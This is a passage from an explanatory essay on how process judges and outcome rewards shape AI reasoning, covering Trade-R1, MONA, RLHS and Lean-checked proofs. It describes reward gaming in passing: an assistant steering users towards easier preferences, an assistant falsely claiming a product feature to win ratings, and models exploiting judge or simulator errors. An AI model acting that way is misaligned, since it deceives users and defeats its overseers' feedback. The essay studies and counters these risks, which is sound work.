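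To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a model judge agreed on where the error was. The remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as the full set with the judge's labels. This filtering can remove many bad labels, but not those where both methods miss the same flaw.

### When the judge knows the result

A judge that reads the steps can still reward luck if it is told whether the answer was right. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, falsely telling judges that a wrong answer was correct made them pass many solutions whose errors they had previously found.

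If seeing a right answer makes the judge more lenient, requiring both a right answer and the judge's approval can lose much of its benefit. In the hard maths example, suppose the judge passes 60% of unsound attempts instead of 20% when it sees a right answer, with no change for sound ones. The unsound share of rewarded attempts then rises from 33% to 60%, close to the 68% from checking answers alone.

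A developer can avoid part of this by having the judge score the reasoning before anyone compares the answer with the reference. The judge may still solve the problem itself and recognise a right answer. Hiding the reference also makes real errors harder to find. A rubric that lists the required steps but leaves out the final answer may be a good compromise.

### A process judge in a noisy market

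Trading is close to the second row of the opening table, because a profit is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. The market reward was how far the chosen stocks beat the market over the next ten days. A model judge scored whether the news supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the news supported the decision. The average of these three scores was the consistency score $s$, between 0 and 1.

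The best-performing reward combined this score with the return $r$:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0 \end{cases}$$

To see why this helps, suppose returns are pure luck and are equally likely to be +10% or −10%.

| Reasoning | Reward after a gain | Reward after a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent ($s=1$) | +15 | −10 | +2.5 |
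| Not consistent at all ($s=0$) | +5 | −20 | −7.5 |

Consistent reasoning receives a higher average reward even though the market provides no information about consistency. Simply multiplying the return by $s$ would give both kinds of reasoning an average reward of zero and reduce the penalty for a badly reasoned loss. When Sun and colleagues tried that, consistency averaged 0.71 on winning trades and 0.58 on losing ones. They interpret the gap as the model avoiding penalties, but the model had no access to the outcomes in advance, so badly supported trades may also have performed worse.

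| Training reward | Consistency, China | Return, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.90 | 32.6% | 16.9% |
| Returns only | 0.44 | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Returns plus a fixed bonus for consistency | 0.96 | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| Returns weighted by consistency | 0.97 | 37.8% | 15.3% |

Training on returns alone raised profits in the Chinese market but halved consistency, and the model did worse on American stocks than it had before training. The weighted reward restored consistency and made the decline on American stocks smaller, but the model still did not beat the untrained one there.

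The returns are weak evidence, since they cover only four months in two markets, and the weighted method's US result had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs. The fall in consistency is more convincing because it is so large. The high consistency scores after training are less convincing than that fall, because the model had trained on that measure. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a trade is sound, since a trade can follow perfectly from the news and still be a bad idea if the price already reflects it.

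### Approval before the result

A judge can't be swayed by a result that hasn't happened yet. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies this to training. At each step, the agent receives an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. Later rewards don't count towards earlier actions, so the agent has no incentive to set up a plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

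An overseer who knew the 8% death rate would give the bypass decision the same credit whether the patient lived or died. In the previous section's terms, the overseer would estimate the action's advantage directly instead of inferring it from noisy returns.

*MONA* mainly aims to prevent exploits that take several steps. Uesato and colleagues describe a related risk, an assistant that gradually steers users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If training rewards total satisfaction, this strategy succeeds. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The agent can still try to make a single action look better than it is, which *MONA* describes as an easier problem to address.

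The drawback is that the agent depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer wrongly believed that the operation killed 60% of patients, training would discourage it however many survived. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where outcome feedback needs only measurements such as power use and area, while process feedback needs an expert who knows what a good layout looks like. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, people held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process.

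A sensible approach is to use outcomes to improve the overseer, and to train the agent on the overseer's approval. Similarly, a hospital can use its records of many operations to correct the estimated death rate without rewarding or punishing any single decision for its result.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", takes almost the opposite approach. Before rating an AI consultant's advice, evaluators see a simulation of what happens after someone follows it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

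Showing an evaluator the simulated outcome of an assistant's advice can expose false claims, although it may seem to invite outcome bias. Suppose a shop's assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has a certain feature. An immediate rating could be excellent, because the customer doesn't know that the claim is false. If the evaluator sees the customer open the box and find the feature missing, the evaluator gains information that the assistant already had or should have had. But if the assistant honestly recommends a reliable television and the simulated one breaks, the evaluator learns only about bad luck.

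Simulation has an advantage over real life here because a developer can run it many times. The bypass patient would die in 8% of simulated futures, and an evaluator who saw only one of those might reject a good decision. Running a hundred simulations would give a good estimate of his chance of survival, provided the simulator is accurate. If the simulator has a systematic error, a model can learn to exploit it, just as it can exploit a judge's errors.

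### Proofs and hidden reasoning

In a machine-checked proof, the process and the outcome are the same thing. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a proof found by luck is still valid if it passes. The remaining risk is that the original question was translated into the wrong formal statement, in which case a valid proof doesn't answer it.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to reward reasoning in logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. A blind guess is right a third of the time, so a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. The model generated an argument for each possible answer in turn and received separate rewards for each argument. Lean could check proofs that a statement was true or false, but "unknown" had no proof to check.

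With Qwen3-8B, translating the problems into formal language raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training. Training mainly on right answers raised it to 92.7%, barely more than the 91.9% from random rewards. Adding the separate process rewards raised it by only one more point, to 93.7%. Letting the model use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs brought it to 96.5%. The study measured the effect of the process rewards by answer accuracy, so it may have missed improvements in the reasoning behind answers that were already right.

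Most tasks have no proof checker, and other process judges need written reasoning to assess. But a model may solve a problem without writing out how, and Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily match what happens inside the network. A judge may therefore be grading a neat derivation that had little to do with how the model found the answer, and rewarding neat derivations could make this mismatch worse.

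A judge can examine an agent's actions, such as which tool it chose and which records it read first, but actions alone may not show why the agent took them. If a model writes down no reasoning and takes no visible steps, a developer can test its method only with questions that a bad method would get wrong.
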